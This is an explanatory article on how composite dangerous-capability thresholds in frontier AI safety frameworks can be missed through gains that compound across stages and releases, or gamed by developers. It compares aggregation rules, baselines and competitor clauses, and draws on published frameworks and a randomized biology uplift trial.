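# Sub-threshold creep and gaming of composite dangerous-capability thresholds for AI

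## What is a composite dangerous-capability threshold?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle models that could help someone cause a catastrophe. Most of these frameworks are based on *capability thresholds*, which are stated levels of ability at which a developer or a regulator requires stronger safeguards or a halt. While some thresholds depend on a single ability, a *composite threshold* depends on several, because the harm it covers requires several kinds of work. Chemical and biological weapons are the standard example. Any composite threshold needs a rule for combining its parts, and under many such rules a model can give a good deal of help in total and still fall short on every part.

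Suppose a state weapons program with trained staff, laboratories and a budget starts using a new AI model at five stages of its work: planning, design, testing, production and deployment. The model's developer has to decide whether the model has reached its threshold for help to such programs. The developer's reviewers score the help at each stage from 0 to 10, having agreed beforehand that 6 counts as serious. They give planning a 4, design a 5, testing a 4, production a 3 and deployment a 5. They mark each stage "below threshold", and the developer releases the model with its ordinary safeguards. All five scores may be right, but nobody was responsible for estimating how much sooner the program would finish with help at all five stages, or how much more likely it would be to finish at all.

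### The terms

*Uplift* is how much a model raises an actor's chance of success, or cuts its time or cost, compared with a *baseline*, a chosen state of the world without that model. If the program would need fifty months with its own staff and ordinary software, and forty with the model, the uplift is ten months. Each kind of uplift is a *dimension*, and the measured or judged result on one dimension is a *component score*. The invented case has five of each.

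The *aggregation rule* turns those scores into one verdict. Under an "any one" rule, the model reaches the threshold if it scores 6 or more at any single stage, which it doesn't. An "all" rule requires at least a 6 at every stage, so the model is even further from the threshold. But if the developer adds the scores and sets the limit at 20 out of 50, the model reaches the threshold with a total of 21.

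Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary framework of the company that makes the Claude models, contains a real example of such a rule, though for a different danger. Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated research as met in either of two situations. The first is that its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a cost within a factor of five. The second is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which requires finding both a doubled rate of progress and a plausible case that automation is substantially responsible. The rule therefore nests an "all" condition inside an "any one" condition, and an outsider can follow its logic even where the measurements are hard.

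That example also shows the difference between a threshold and its *trigger*, the measurable condition that counts as reaching it. "Dramatic acceleration" is the threshold, a worrying level of capability, and the doubled rate is the trigger, which somebody could in principle measure. A developer can set a threshold without publishing a trigger, in which case it uses its own judgement to decide whether the threshold has been reached.

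A *rule-out* is a developer's finding that a model has not reached a threshold. Anthropic (2026) announced one in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, on an earlier threshold for automated AI research, but conceded that confident rule-outs were becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model that reaches none of the company's levels as an acceptable risk for further development and release, because the model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. That is a fair inference for a danger with one dimension, but the invented case shows how it could fail for a danger with five if the developer assesses each dimension alone.

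### Why help to a state program has several dimensions

Weapons thresholds began with a simpler worry, that AI would help amateurs. Anthropic still has a threshold of this kind, for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. Such people mostly lack knowledge, including the practical knowledge needed to work out why an attempt failed. Testers can partly measure how much a model helps by running an experiment. They recruit volunteers with the right background, give half of them the model, set everyone a harmless stand-in task and compare how far the two groups get. Success at the task is a single outcome that covers most of what matters.

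A state program starts from somewhere else. It already employs people who know the textbook material, so a model that recites the textbook adds little. The help that counts for such a program comes in other forms:

- The model can save time, by doing in an afternoon the reading, calculation or data analysis that would occupy a trained scientist for weeks.
- It can stand in for specialists whom the program cannot hire, because few exist and most would refuse.
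- It can check designs and catch errors before the program spends months on a version that was never going to work.
- It can plan, putting tasks in a sensible order and spotting the one that will hold up the rest.

Knowledge still belongs on the list, since even good staff run into questions outside their own training. It just no longer dominates.

These forms of help are measured in different units. A reviewer might count saved time in months, replaced specialists in people, and better checking in failed attempts avoided. Comparing three months saved on design with one failure avoided in testing requires facts about the program that the reviewer usually doesn't have. Reviewers also can't run the volunteer experiment on a state weapons program, so they test each piece of the work with substitutes such as question sets and design exercises, and rely on expert opinion for the rest. It is natural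 to score those pieces one at a time, but no single test measures the change in the whole program's prospects, which is what matters.

### The CB-2 threshold

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) is an example of a composite threshold. The wording below comes from version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July 2026. Earlier versions defined the threshold differently. According to Anthropic's version history, a March 2025 version concerned substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programs.

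Under the current text, a model reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic then restates this in terms of a well-resourced team, which could use the model to design and deploy a weapon from end to end when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

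Nearly every phrase in that restatement carries a condition, and Anthropic puts much of the detail in footnotes.

Anthropic lists the components of "end-to-end" as agent design, verification and validation, formulation, and dissemination. "Agent" here means the chemical or biological agent, not an AI agent. Anthropic puts "as relevant" before the list, so a component that a particular weapon does not need can presumably be left out.

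The team has, for example, millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programs. Anthropic says it has in mind teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors. Such a team has far more resources than an amateur and far fewer than a major power could provide.

The "small number" of such specialists in the world could be in the hundreds. A model only has to help the team as much as recruiting one of them would, rather than match a whole institute of experts.

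The word "otherwise" refers to a baseline. Anthropic's example is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline does not move forward with each new release. The weapons in question could cause events with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

Anthropic does not give an explicit aggregation rule, and the text supports two readings. On the stricter reading, "end-to-end" plus a list joined by "and" amounts to an "all" rule, under which the model must be good enough at every relevant component, so one weak component keeps it below the threshold. On the other reading, the components describe what the *team* must be able to do with the model's help. If the team's own staff can manage formulation, the model's weakness at formulation does not matter, and crossing the threshold depends on whether the model fills whatever gap the missing specialist leaves.

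The second reading fits the grammar better, because the team is the subject of the sentence and the model is its tool. It also fits the stated purpose, substitution for one scarce person. On this reading, the invented program could cross the threshold without a 6 at any stage, provided that its staff could do the rest. But this reading is much harder to apply, because a reviewer can test a model on one component in a week or two but has to imagine the gap in a hypothetical team. A developer may therefore hold the second reading in principle but drift towards the stricter one when interpreting test results, treating a low score on one component as a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed the threshold.

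On either reading, the wording also seems to leave out help to a program that already employs the specialist, because the test is whether the team would otherwise need to recruit one. A model can still help such a program a lot by speeding up its work, reducing failed attempts and improving its planning, without replacing anybody. A careful assessor might count this help under the opening sentence about scarce expertise, since a specialist who works three times as fast is in a sense less scarce, but that requires a generous reading.

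The policy also has no measurable trigger for CB-2. Anthropic says it cannot give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, because AI is developing so quickly. It asks instead for analysis and argument, though it acknowledges that actors may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

Once a model reaches CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones for the amateur threshold (automated filters on dangerous requests, vetted access for trusted users, continual attempts to break the safeguards) to a wider set of uses. It also plans to identify the most worrying pathways and give policymakers proposals for early detection and response. For the industry as a whole, it recommends a stricter standard, under which there must be a strong argument that even well-staffed, well-funded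 attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the model. That would probably require security at about the fourth of the five levels for protecting AI models defined by RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic does not commit to meeting the industry-wide standard on its own.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two biological and chemical levels. A model is "High" if it gives people with only a basic relevant background meaningful help towards creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can complete a threat's full engineering cycle through connected equipment without human involvement. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would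 rewrite the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September, when its *Path to Astra* placed the Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind follows version 3.1 of Google's framework, dated April 2026. A model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk if, in reference scenarios, it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause severe additional expected harm compared with a world without generative AI. Google has added a lower "tracked" level for attacks by the same actors that could do significant but not severe harm.

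The invented state program fits awkwardly into all three. If it is well funded, it falls outside both of Google's levels, which extend only to medium resources. OpenAI's Critical level covers help to experts and has an explicit "or", but its first branch applies only if the model *enables* the expert, and a model arguably does not enable an expert who would have succeeded without it two years later. Anthropic comes closest to describing a competent program with a gap in it, and is the only one of the three to list the components of the work. Google's use of expected harm has an advantage, because expected harm is a single quantity to which help of any kind can contribute. In principle, the framework therefore already requires a total, though an assessor may still score the pieces separately.

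### Three different problems

*Sub-threshold creep* is growth in total uplift through steps that each stay below a trigger. It can happen across dimensions, as in the invented case, where one model helped a little at each of five stages. It can also happen across releases. Suppose the developer releases a new version every few months, and each raises the design score by half a point. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one will see little change and find nothing to report for years. Both kinds of creep can occur together, with small gains on every dimension in every release.

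Neither requires bad intent. The reviewers in the invented case were honest, and more honesty would not have changed their verdict. Creep comes from how a company divides the work. One group tests design and another tests planning, each reports against its own limit, and management sees only whether each limit has been crossed. Small gains are also easy to miss in the ordinary noise of testing. This could happen even at a company that spends heavily on safety and publishes everything it finds.

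By contrast, a developer *games* a threshold when it picks tests, scores, definitions or baselines to avoid meeting a trigger, while the danger stays much the same. Suppose the design score in the invented case had been 6, and the company had then swapped the test for one on which the model scored 5. The swap is a correction if the old test was faulty, but it is gaming if the old test was sound and the company wanted to avoid the cost of stronger safeguards. The paperwork might be identical in both cases. Motives can also be mixed, since a team under pressure to release will tend to find faults in tests with unwelcome results and overlook faults in the others.

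Someone who reads only "below threshold" in a published assessment cannot tell an accurate rule-out from creep or gaming. To do so, they would need the component scores, earlier releases' scores on the same tests, and an account of when and why the developer chose those tests.

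## How can uplift across several dimensions add up when no trigger trips?

The reviewers in the invented case scored help at each stage from 0 to 10, but the sum of those scores has no obvious meaning. Chances of success are easier to work with because they combine by a known rule. Suppose the same program must get through all five stages, with a 0.5 chance at each, and success at one stage doesn't affect the chance of success at another. Its chance of completing all five is 0.5^5, or about 3.1%.

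If a model raises the program's chance of success at every stage from 0.5 to 0.7, each chance is 1.4 times as high. The program's chance of completing all the stages rises to 16.8%, which is 5.4 times as high as without the model. If the developer has set a trigger at 1.5 times for each stage, no trigger trips.

The gains multiply because more programs get through each stage to attempt the next. Of 1,000 such programs without the model, 500 get through planning, 250 get through design, and 31 finish. With the model, 700 get through planning, 490 get through design, and 168 finish.

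Much smaller gains build up in the same way. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) gives a 10% increase on a single dimension, such as accuracy or completeness, as an example of a detectable gain that might not be significant. If each such gain raised the chance of success at its stage by a tenth, five of them would raise the overall chance by 61%. This is a strong assumption, since answers that are a tenth more accurate need not produce a tenth more successes. Raman and colleagues would still treat small gains as a reason to look for danger more widely or in more depth.

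### Four aggregation rules

To compare aggregation rules, we need some standard of what counts as serious. Suppose the developer wants stronger safeguards whenever a model raises a program's overall chance of success by at least five percentage points. It could try to capture this with any of four rules:

- "Any one": the model reaches the threshold if it multiplies the chance at any stage by 1.5 or more.
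- "All": it must do so at every stage.
- Weighted sum: the developer adds up the percentage gains, here with equal weights, and the limit is 150.
- Product: the developer multiplies the five ratios together, and the limit is 2.6, because 2.6 times 3.1% is about five points more than 3.1%.

The table applies these rules to the main example and five variations. Each stage starts at 0.5 unless the row gives another figure.

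| Help from the model | Overall chance | Any one | All | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times at all five stages | 3.1% → 16.8% | no | no | yes (200) | yes (5.4) |
| 1.6 times at one stage only | 3.1% → 5.0% | yes | no | no (60) | no (1.6) |
| 1.8 times at four stages, none at the fifth | 3.1% → 32.8% | yes | no | yes (320) | yes (10.5) |
| 1.28 times at all five stages | 3.1% → 10.7% | no | no | no (140) | yes (3.4) |
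| 1.4 times at four stages, with the fifth stuck at 0.01 | 0.06% → 0.24% | no | no | yes (160) | yes (3.8) |
| 1.15 times at all five stages, each starting at 0.8 | 32.8% → 65.9% | no | no | no (75) | no (2.0) |

The "any one" rule misses help that is spread thinly across stages, and it flags a model that adds less than two percentage points to the overall chance of success by helping at a single stage. The "all" rule does worst. It misses even the model that raises the program's chance from 3% to 33%, because that model doesn't help at one stage. It rarely flags a model needlessly, but it would flag one that multiplies an amateur's chance at every stage by 1.5, even if the amateur started with a one-in-ten chance at each stage and the overall chance rose only from 1 in 100,000 to about 8 in 100,000.

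The sum catches the main example but misses the 1.28 case, because adding gains understates their combined effect when they multiply. It also needs weights, and no set is obviously right. A developer that gives planning a low weight will hardly count help with planning, even though a failure there ends the program just as a failure anywhere else would. If the developer averages the scores and keeps the limit at 1.5, the main example stays under it, at 1.4, whatever the weights.

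The product rule does best on these rows, but it wrongly flags the program with one stage stuck at 0.01, whose chance of success is still tiny. More worryingly, it misses the strong program in the last row, whose chance of success rises by 33 percentage points. A ratio has little room to grow when the starting chance is high, so a cap on ratios is weakest for the most capable actors.

There is a principled argument for limiting total risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies first set a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm they will accept. The company then maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm and works out the level of ability at which risk would exceed the limit. In the main example, a limit of five points allows an equal gain of only 1.21 times at each stage, so a developer would have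 to set per-stage triggers at 1.21, not 1.5, to protect the total. But those triggers would also flag a model whose only effect was to multiply the chance at one stage by 1.3, which adds less than one point.

Koessler and colleagues still advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, because risk estimates are highly unreliable. Converting the product rule's ratio into a chance of harm has the same problem, since errors compound across stages just as gains do. Few experts could tell from outside whether a program's true chance at each stage is 0.4 or 0.6, yet its overall starting chance would be 1.0% in the first case and 7.8% in the second.

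### The sum-of-fractions rule

Regulators of hazardous substances have faced a similar problem. A worker may breathe several solvents at once, each below its own limit, and still take in too much in total. US workplace rules therefore require employers to divide each substance's concentration by its limit and add up the fractions. The total must not exceed 1. Three solvents at 50%, 40% and 30% of their limits add up to 1.2, so the mixture breaks the rule even though each solvent is within its own limit. US nuclear rules treat mixtures of radioactive materials in the same way.

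Adding is reasonable when the parts contribute to the same harm. Radioactive materials all add to a radiation dose, and workplace health specialists use the chemical version mainly for substances that affect the same organ or system. The five stages meet this condition because they all contribute to one outcome.

The rule needs one change before it can handle uplift. A useless model has a ratio of 1 at every stage, and 1 divided by 1.5 is already two-thirds, so five stages of no help at all would come to 3.3 and fail. Logarithms solve this, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Write u₁ to u₅ for the five ratios and keep the limit of 1.5 for each. The rule becomes:

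log u₁ / log 1.5 + log u₂ / log 1.5 + … + log u₅ / log 1.5 ≤ 1

Multiply both sides by log 1.5, and use the fact that adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the numbers:

u₁ × u₂ × u₃ × u₄ × u₅ ≤ 1.5

So on logarithmic scores, the sum-of-fractions rule caps the overall product at the level that used to apply to a single stage. In the main example, each stage uses 0.83 of the allowance, and the total is 4.15.

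A cap of 1.5 on the combined uplift is very strict, since it allows each of five equal stages a gain of only 8%. The developer can loosen it by putting the logarithm of a higher cap in the denominator. With the cap of 2.6 used above, the main example scores 1.76 and still fails. If the developer sets different limits for different stages, the test caps a weighted product, in which a gain counts for less at a stage with a higher limit.

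A model that gives bad advice at one stage scores below 1 there, and the negative logarithm of that score would offset real help at other stages. This offset is correct if the program follows the bad advice. But a competent program would probably notice and stop using the model for that stage, so it is safer to count negative logarithms as zero.

### The bottleneck objection

This arithmetic treats equal gains at different stages as equally valuable. Critics can reply that real programs fail for particular reasons. Suppose the program needs a closely guarded material, so its chance of succeeding at production is only 0.01. With a 0.5 chance at each of the other four stages, it succeeds 0.06% of the time. A model that multiplies the chance at each of those four by 1.4 raises this to 0.24%. Even a model that made all four certain would only bring the program to 1%, because a chain of necessary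 stages can't succeed more often than its weakest stage. On this view, a developer that adds up help with planning, design and testing is counting gains that don't matter, and will impose costly safeguards on a model that has changed almost nothing.

I think this is right wherever the bottleneck is real and will last. It also makes "any one" easier to defend than the table suggests. The most dangerous thing a model can do for such a program is to remove the bottleneck. If it raises the chance of success at production from 0.01 to 0.1, the ratio at that stage is 10, which immediately trips a trigger of 1.5. Someone who believes that danger mostly arises this way has little need for a total.

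Raman and colleagues consider a version of the objection. They accept that giving novices knowledge about weapons may look tolerable if the chance of deploying one is near zero, for example because they can't get the materials. They still set their thresholds conservatively, because there are no reliable estimates of that chance. This reasoning is weaker where someone has good evidence that the bottleneck is real.

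A second reply is that the program may later solve its production problem by finding a supplier or using another tool. If the chance of success at production then rises to 0.5, the program succeeds 12% of the time with the model's help at the other four stages, compared with 3.1% without it. The developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download.

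The objection is also weaker for state programs than for amateurs. A program with laboratories, staff and a budget is less likely to have a stage near zero. It may still be held back by the lack of one world-leading specialist, as in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, but the model might supply that expertise. The disagreement therefore depends on facts about actors that testing the model can't establish, which gives a developer that wants a lower verdict some freedom to assume a bottleneck.

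### When the stages are not independent

The figure of 5.4 also assumes that the stages succeed or fail independently and that each can be attempted only once. The next table keeps the same average chance of success per stage, 0.5 without the model and 0.7 with it, but changes how the stages combine.

| How the stages fit together | Without the model | With the model | Ratio | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
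| Independent, one attempt | 3.1% | 16.8% | 5.4 | 13.7 |
| Half the programs strong at every stage, half weak | 29.5% | 50.5% | 1.7 | 21.0 |
| All five stages succeed or fail together | 50.0% | 70.0% | 1.4 | 20.0 |
| Three attempts at each stage | 51.3% | 87.2% | 1.7 | 35.9 |
| Ten attempts at the whole sequence | 27.2% | 84.1% | 3.1 | 56.9 |
| Two independent routes through each stage | 23.7% | 62.4% | 2.6 | 38.7 |

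In the second row, strong programs go from 0.9 to 1.0 at each stage and weak ones from 0.1 to 0.4. This correlation is likely in practice, because good management and staff help at every stage. The strong programs would usually finish anyway, so the model multiplies the overall chance by much less. If the stages always succeed or fail together, they are in effect one stage, and the gains don't compound.

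Every change in the table lowers the ratio, which partly supports the objection that the main example overstates the problem. But every change also increases the gain in percentage points. Programs that can retry, or that have strong staff throughout, start with a higher chance of success, so a larger gain can still produce a smaller ratio. A developer that counts only ratios would therefore see less uplift in the cases where the model leads to more completed weapons.

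With unlimited attempts, both programs eventually succeed, and the model only saves time. A stage with a 0.5 chance of success takes two attempts on average, and one with a 0.7 chance takes 1.43. At five months per attempt, the average length of the whole program falls from fifty months to about thirty-six. This 29% saving is the same as at each stage, because the stages' times are added together, whereas their chances of success are multiplied. A percentage trigger on time therefore cannot miss the total as the 1.5 trigger did, but a trigger in months can, because each stage saves just under three months while the program saves fourteen.

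Substitution works partly like repetition, since a second route through a stage is much like a second attempt. But programs can also reassign people. If the model takes over work on four stages, managers can move staff to the fifth, where the model doesn't help. Suppose this raises the chance of success at the fifth stage from 0.5 to 0.6. The overall chance then rises from 12% to 14.4%, but a reviewer who tests the model on the fifth stage will find no uplift.

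### What a randomized trial found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public experiment on a sequence of laboratory tasks. This randomized trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five harmless tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All participants could use the internet, and half could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

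The researchers had expected gains to compound. To decide how many people they needed, they assumed that the models would raise success from 53% to 58% on cell culture (1.09 times), from 58.5% to 85.5% on cloning (1.46 times) and from 42% to 63% on virus production (1.5 times). Assuming a moderate correlation between two of the tasks, they predicted that the completion rate for the sequence would rise from 18.8% to 40.4% (2.1 times).

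Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). On single tasks, the group with models did 1.25 times as well at cell culture, 0.85 times as well at cloning and 1.54 times as well at virus production, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers then pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand, and estimated an effect of 1.42 times on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

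The interval around the 1.42 ratio is too wide to justify raising it to the fifth power and reporting an uplift of nearly six times. If the same ratio applied at five independent stages, each starting with a 0.5 chance of success, the lower end of the interval would cut the overall chance to about a fifth of what it was, and the upper end would make success certain.

The main result doesn't refute compounding either. Only nine people finished the whole sequence, and two more finishers in the group with models would have put that group ahead. The 95% interval for the ratio on the whole sequence runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Three independent gains of 1.4 would multiply to 2.7, just outside that interval, so the trial is slight evidence against the simplest version of compounding for novices. But the measured gains weren't equal, and compounding them predicts only a modest overall gain. Participants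 had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the 1.54 for virus production already includes the help with cell culture. Multiplying it by the 0.85 for cloning gives 1.3, which is well inside the interval and close to the pooled estimate of 1.32 for the core sequence. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds.

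Success on one task was far from independent of success on the others. In the group without models, about 55% succeeded at cell culture, 18% at cloning and 12% at virus production. If those successes had been independent, about one person in the group would have completed all three, but five did. The cell-culture requirement explains part of this. Individual ability probably explains some of the rest, since people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning also did better at cell culture.

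There are also signs that the models helped a little with many steps. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and for 21 of them, more people reached the step in the group with models than in the group without. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. The exception was the final step of cloning, a task on which the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. This looks like a small bottleneck, where models help with almost every step but fail at one necessary task, so there is no gain overall.

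Several features of the design limit what the trial can show about compounding in a weapons program. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked. They never joined the tasks into one project, and the researchers supplied the DNA for virus production, so a cloning mistake did not carry over to that step. The participants were also novices using mid-2025 models. Trained staff would need less basic help, but they would be better at spotting wrong answers and asking the right follow-up questions, so the effect could be larger or smaller for them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their findings as an estimate of worst-case risk.

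A developer could still cite the trial as evidence that uplift per task is below 1.5, since the central estimate is 1.42. Raman and colleagues suggest a stricter test, which requires a larger sample when the interval overlaps the threshold. The interval's upper end is 2.62, so by that test the trial could not rule out uplift of 1.5 or more on a single task, let alone across a sequence.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

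A developer can avoid component scores by measuring the output of the whole process. Anthropic does this in part of its threshold for automated research, which applies to fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. It names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI as examples.

This threshold can be met in two ways. The first, full replacement of the research and engineering staff, works like an "all" rule. A model that could do nine-tenths of the staff's work would not meet it, even if the remaining tenth were the only thing keeping the laboratory from working much faster. The second, a dramatic acceleration of progress, is meant to cover that case. It depends on the overall pace, so a developer does not have to decide which skill matters most.

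Anthropic's example of how to measure that pace multiplies the components, as with the five stages. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold gain. Progress is measured on a logarithmic scale, and neither component has a limit of its own.

This branch is demanding because its conditions are joined by "and". Besides the plausible link to automation, the pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. In July 2026 Anthropic added that it would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if AI had made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. It reasoned that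 the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend might just continue.

That is a sensible choice for AI research but would be a bad one for weapons. If export controls halved the speed of a weapons program and a model then doubled it, the program would be back at its original speed because the model had cancelled the effect of the controls.

For now the problem does not arise, because Anthropic evaluates only AI research under this threshold. It says that this field probably suits current systems best and is easier to assess than the others, and that faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other threats. As a result, a model could dramatically speed up weapons research, as the threshold describes, without meeting either of the conditions Anthropic checks.

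## How can successive releases pass a limit that no single release crosses?

An aggregation rule compares one model with one baseline, but developers release models in series. If the baseline rises with each release, even a good rule can pass every model while the series as a whole greatly improves a weapons program's prospects.

In the example where a program starts with a 3.1% chance of completing all five stages, a developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that makes success at least 1.5 times as likely as the best model already available does. The developer then releases six models, each of which makes success 1.3 times as likely as the one before.

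| Release | Compared with the best model already available | Compared with the start | Program's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.3 | 1.3 | 4.1% |
| Second | 1.3 | 1.69 | 5.3% |
| Third | 1.3 | 2.2 | 6.9% |
| Fourth | 1.3 | 2.9 | 8.9% |
| Fifth | 1.3 | 3.7 | 11.6% |
| Sixth | 1.3 | 4.8 | 15.1% |

No release reaches 1.5, so the developer never has to act, but after the sixth release the program is 4.8 times as likely to succeed as it was at the start. If the developer had kept its original baseline, the second release would have crossed the limit, at 1.69.

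Gains can be multiplied across releases without the independence assumption needed to multiply them across stages. Each ratio divides the program's chance of success with the new model by its chance with the old one, so the product of the ratios is the chance with the last model divided by the chance with the first, provided that reviewers measure the same kind of program each time.

Whether a model crosses the limit also depends on how often the developer releases. If the developer had kept the first model in-house and published only the second, the second would have shown a gain of 1.69 over the market and crossed the limit. Developers can stay under the limit this way without planning to, since companies have commercial reasons to release often. Lowering the limit doesn't help much either. A limit of 1.2 would catch this series but not one with steps of 1.19, and current tests can't reliably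 measure differences that small. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the interval for uplift on a typical task included no effect, the gain from one release, and the gain from two.

Koessler and colleagues argue that any limit on added risk should use absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. An absolute limit helps here because the increases in the program's chance of success grow, from 0.9 percentage points for the first release to 3.5 for the sixth. But the first model to exceed a limit of five points per release would be the eighth, by which time the program would have a 25% chance of success. If the five-point limit applied to the total increase since the start, the fourth model would exceed it.

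A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. Once one model crosses the limit, every better model does too, so the developer needs higher thresholds to tell them apart. The baseline also becomes harder to reproduce. To measure uplift over 2023 technology, reviewers need a comparison group that works without newer AI, which much everyday software now includes. They could instead multiply the measured gains from each release, but errors would compound. If six ratios are each 10% too high, their product is 77% too high.

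### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two baselines for measuring *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to the baseline. A *pre-AI* baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI* baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises whenever somebody releases a more dangerous one. Alaga and Chen found developers' safety policies inconsistent about which baseline they used. They warn that under post-AI baselines each model can seem to add little risk while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

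Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly define their weapons thresholds relative to pre-AI baselines, so in principle a long series of small releases should eventually cross them.

Other companies have built the moving baseline into the threshold itself. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, quotes several examples. In its 2025 framework, Microsoft considers the uplift a model gives beyond currently available tools, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon measures uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search", which may or may not include other companies' models.

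Meta's 2025 framework is the most permissive of these if read literally. A model reaches its critical threshold only if a particular catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same month, neither model would reach the threshold, because an attacker could use the other one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies this test in practice.

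### Clauses about competitors

A company can also use a moving baseline when it chooses safeguards for a model that has already reached a threshold. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. This could let a company lower its safeguards when a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

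Anthropic's clause became broader over time. Its original 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on course to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to act. The May 2025 policy, since replaced, kept that wording.

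OpenAI's first framework had no such clause, but OpenAI added one in April 2025 with more conditions. Before lowering its safeguards, it must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer.

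This last condition sets a floor, though perhaps a low one. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a competitor's stop 60%. OpenAI could weaken its filters until they stop just over 60%, which would let through nearly 40% of dangerous requests instead of 5%. Two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other, because neither may go below the other. But a third company whose filters stop only 30% would lower the floor for both.

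In February 2025, Google wrote that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but still allowed itself to adjust a model's security level if the model was no more capable than public models that had weaker security.

Before using such a clause, a company has to establish that the other developer's model is dangerous enough, that the model's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that lowering its own safeguards would add little risk. The danger is hard to establish even for a company's own models. When Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Outsiders know even less, because companies may keep some protections confidential and different training methods can achieve the same result.

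For misuse, the third claim depends on what attackers do. Lowering safeguards adds no risk only if attackers already know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely. Their analysis covers what the policies permit and does not show that any company has lowered its safeguards in this way.

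### Several developers, one baseline

Suppose three companies, A, B and C, take turns to release the six models in the table, each no more than 1.3 times as useful to the program as the best model already on the market. A's second model is the fourth in the series, and it is 2.2 times as useful as A's first. It would cross the limit of 1.5 if it were compared with A's previous model, but it is compared with the best on the market, which B and C have improved in the meantime. With ten companies taking turns, each could release a model almost fourteen times as useful as its own last one without crossing the limit.

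A fixed baseline catches this but divides the burden unevenly. The second release crosses the limit at 1.69, so B has to add safeguards even though its step was no larger than A's, and A's first model stays on the market without them. B could fairly complain, but only until C's first model and A's second crossed the limit too.

The example assumes that an attacker uses only the best model. Suppose instead that A's model multiplies the program's chance of success by 1.4 at both planning and design, and B's model does the same at testing and production. Either model alone raises the overall chance from 3.1% to 6.1%, so a reviewer who compares the two will conclude that B's model adds nothing. But a program that uses both has a 12% chance, nearly double what it would have with A's model alone. To measure the marginal risk of B's release, the reviewer has to compare the world with A's model to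 the world with both, which is more work than comparing two sets of test scores.

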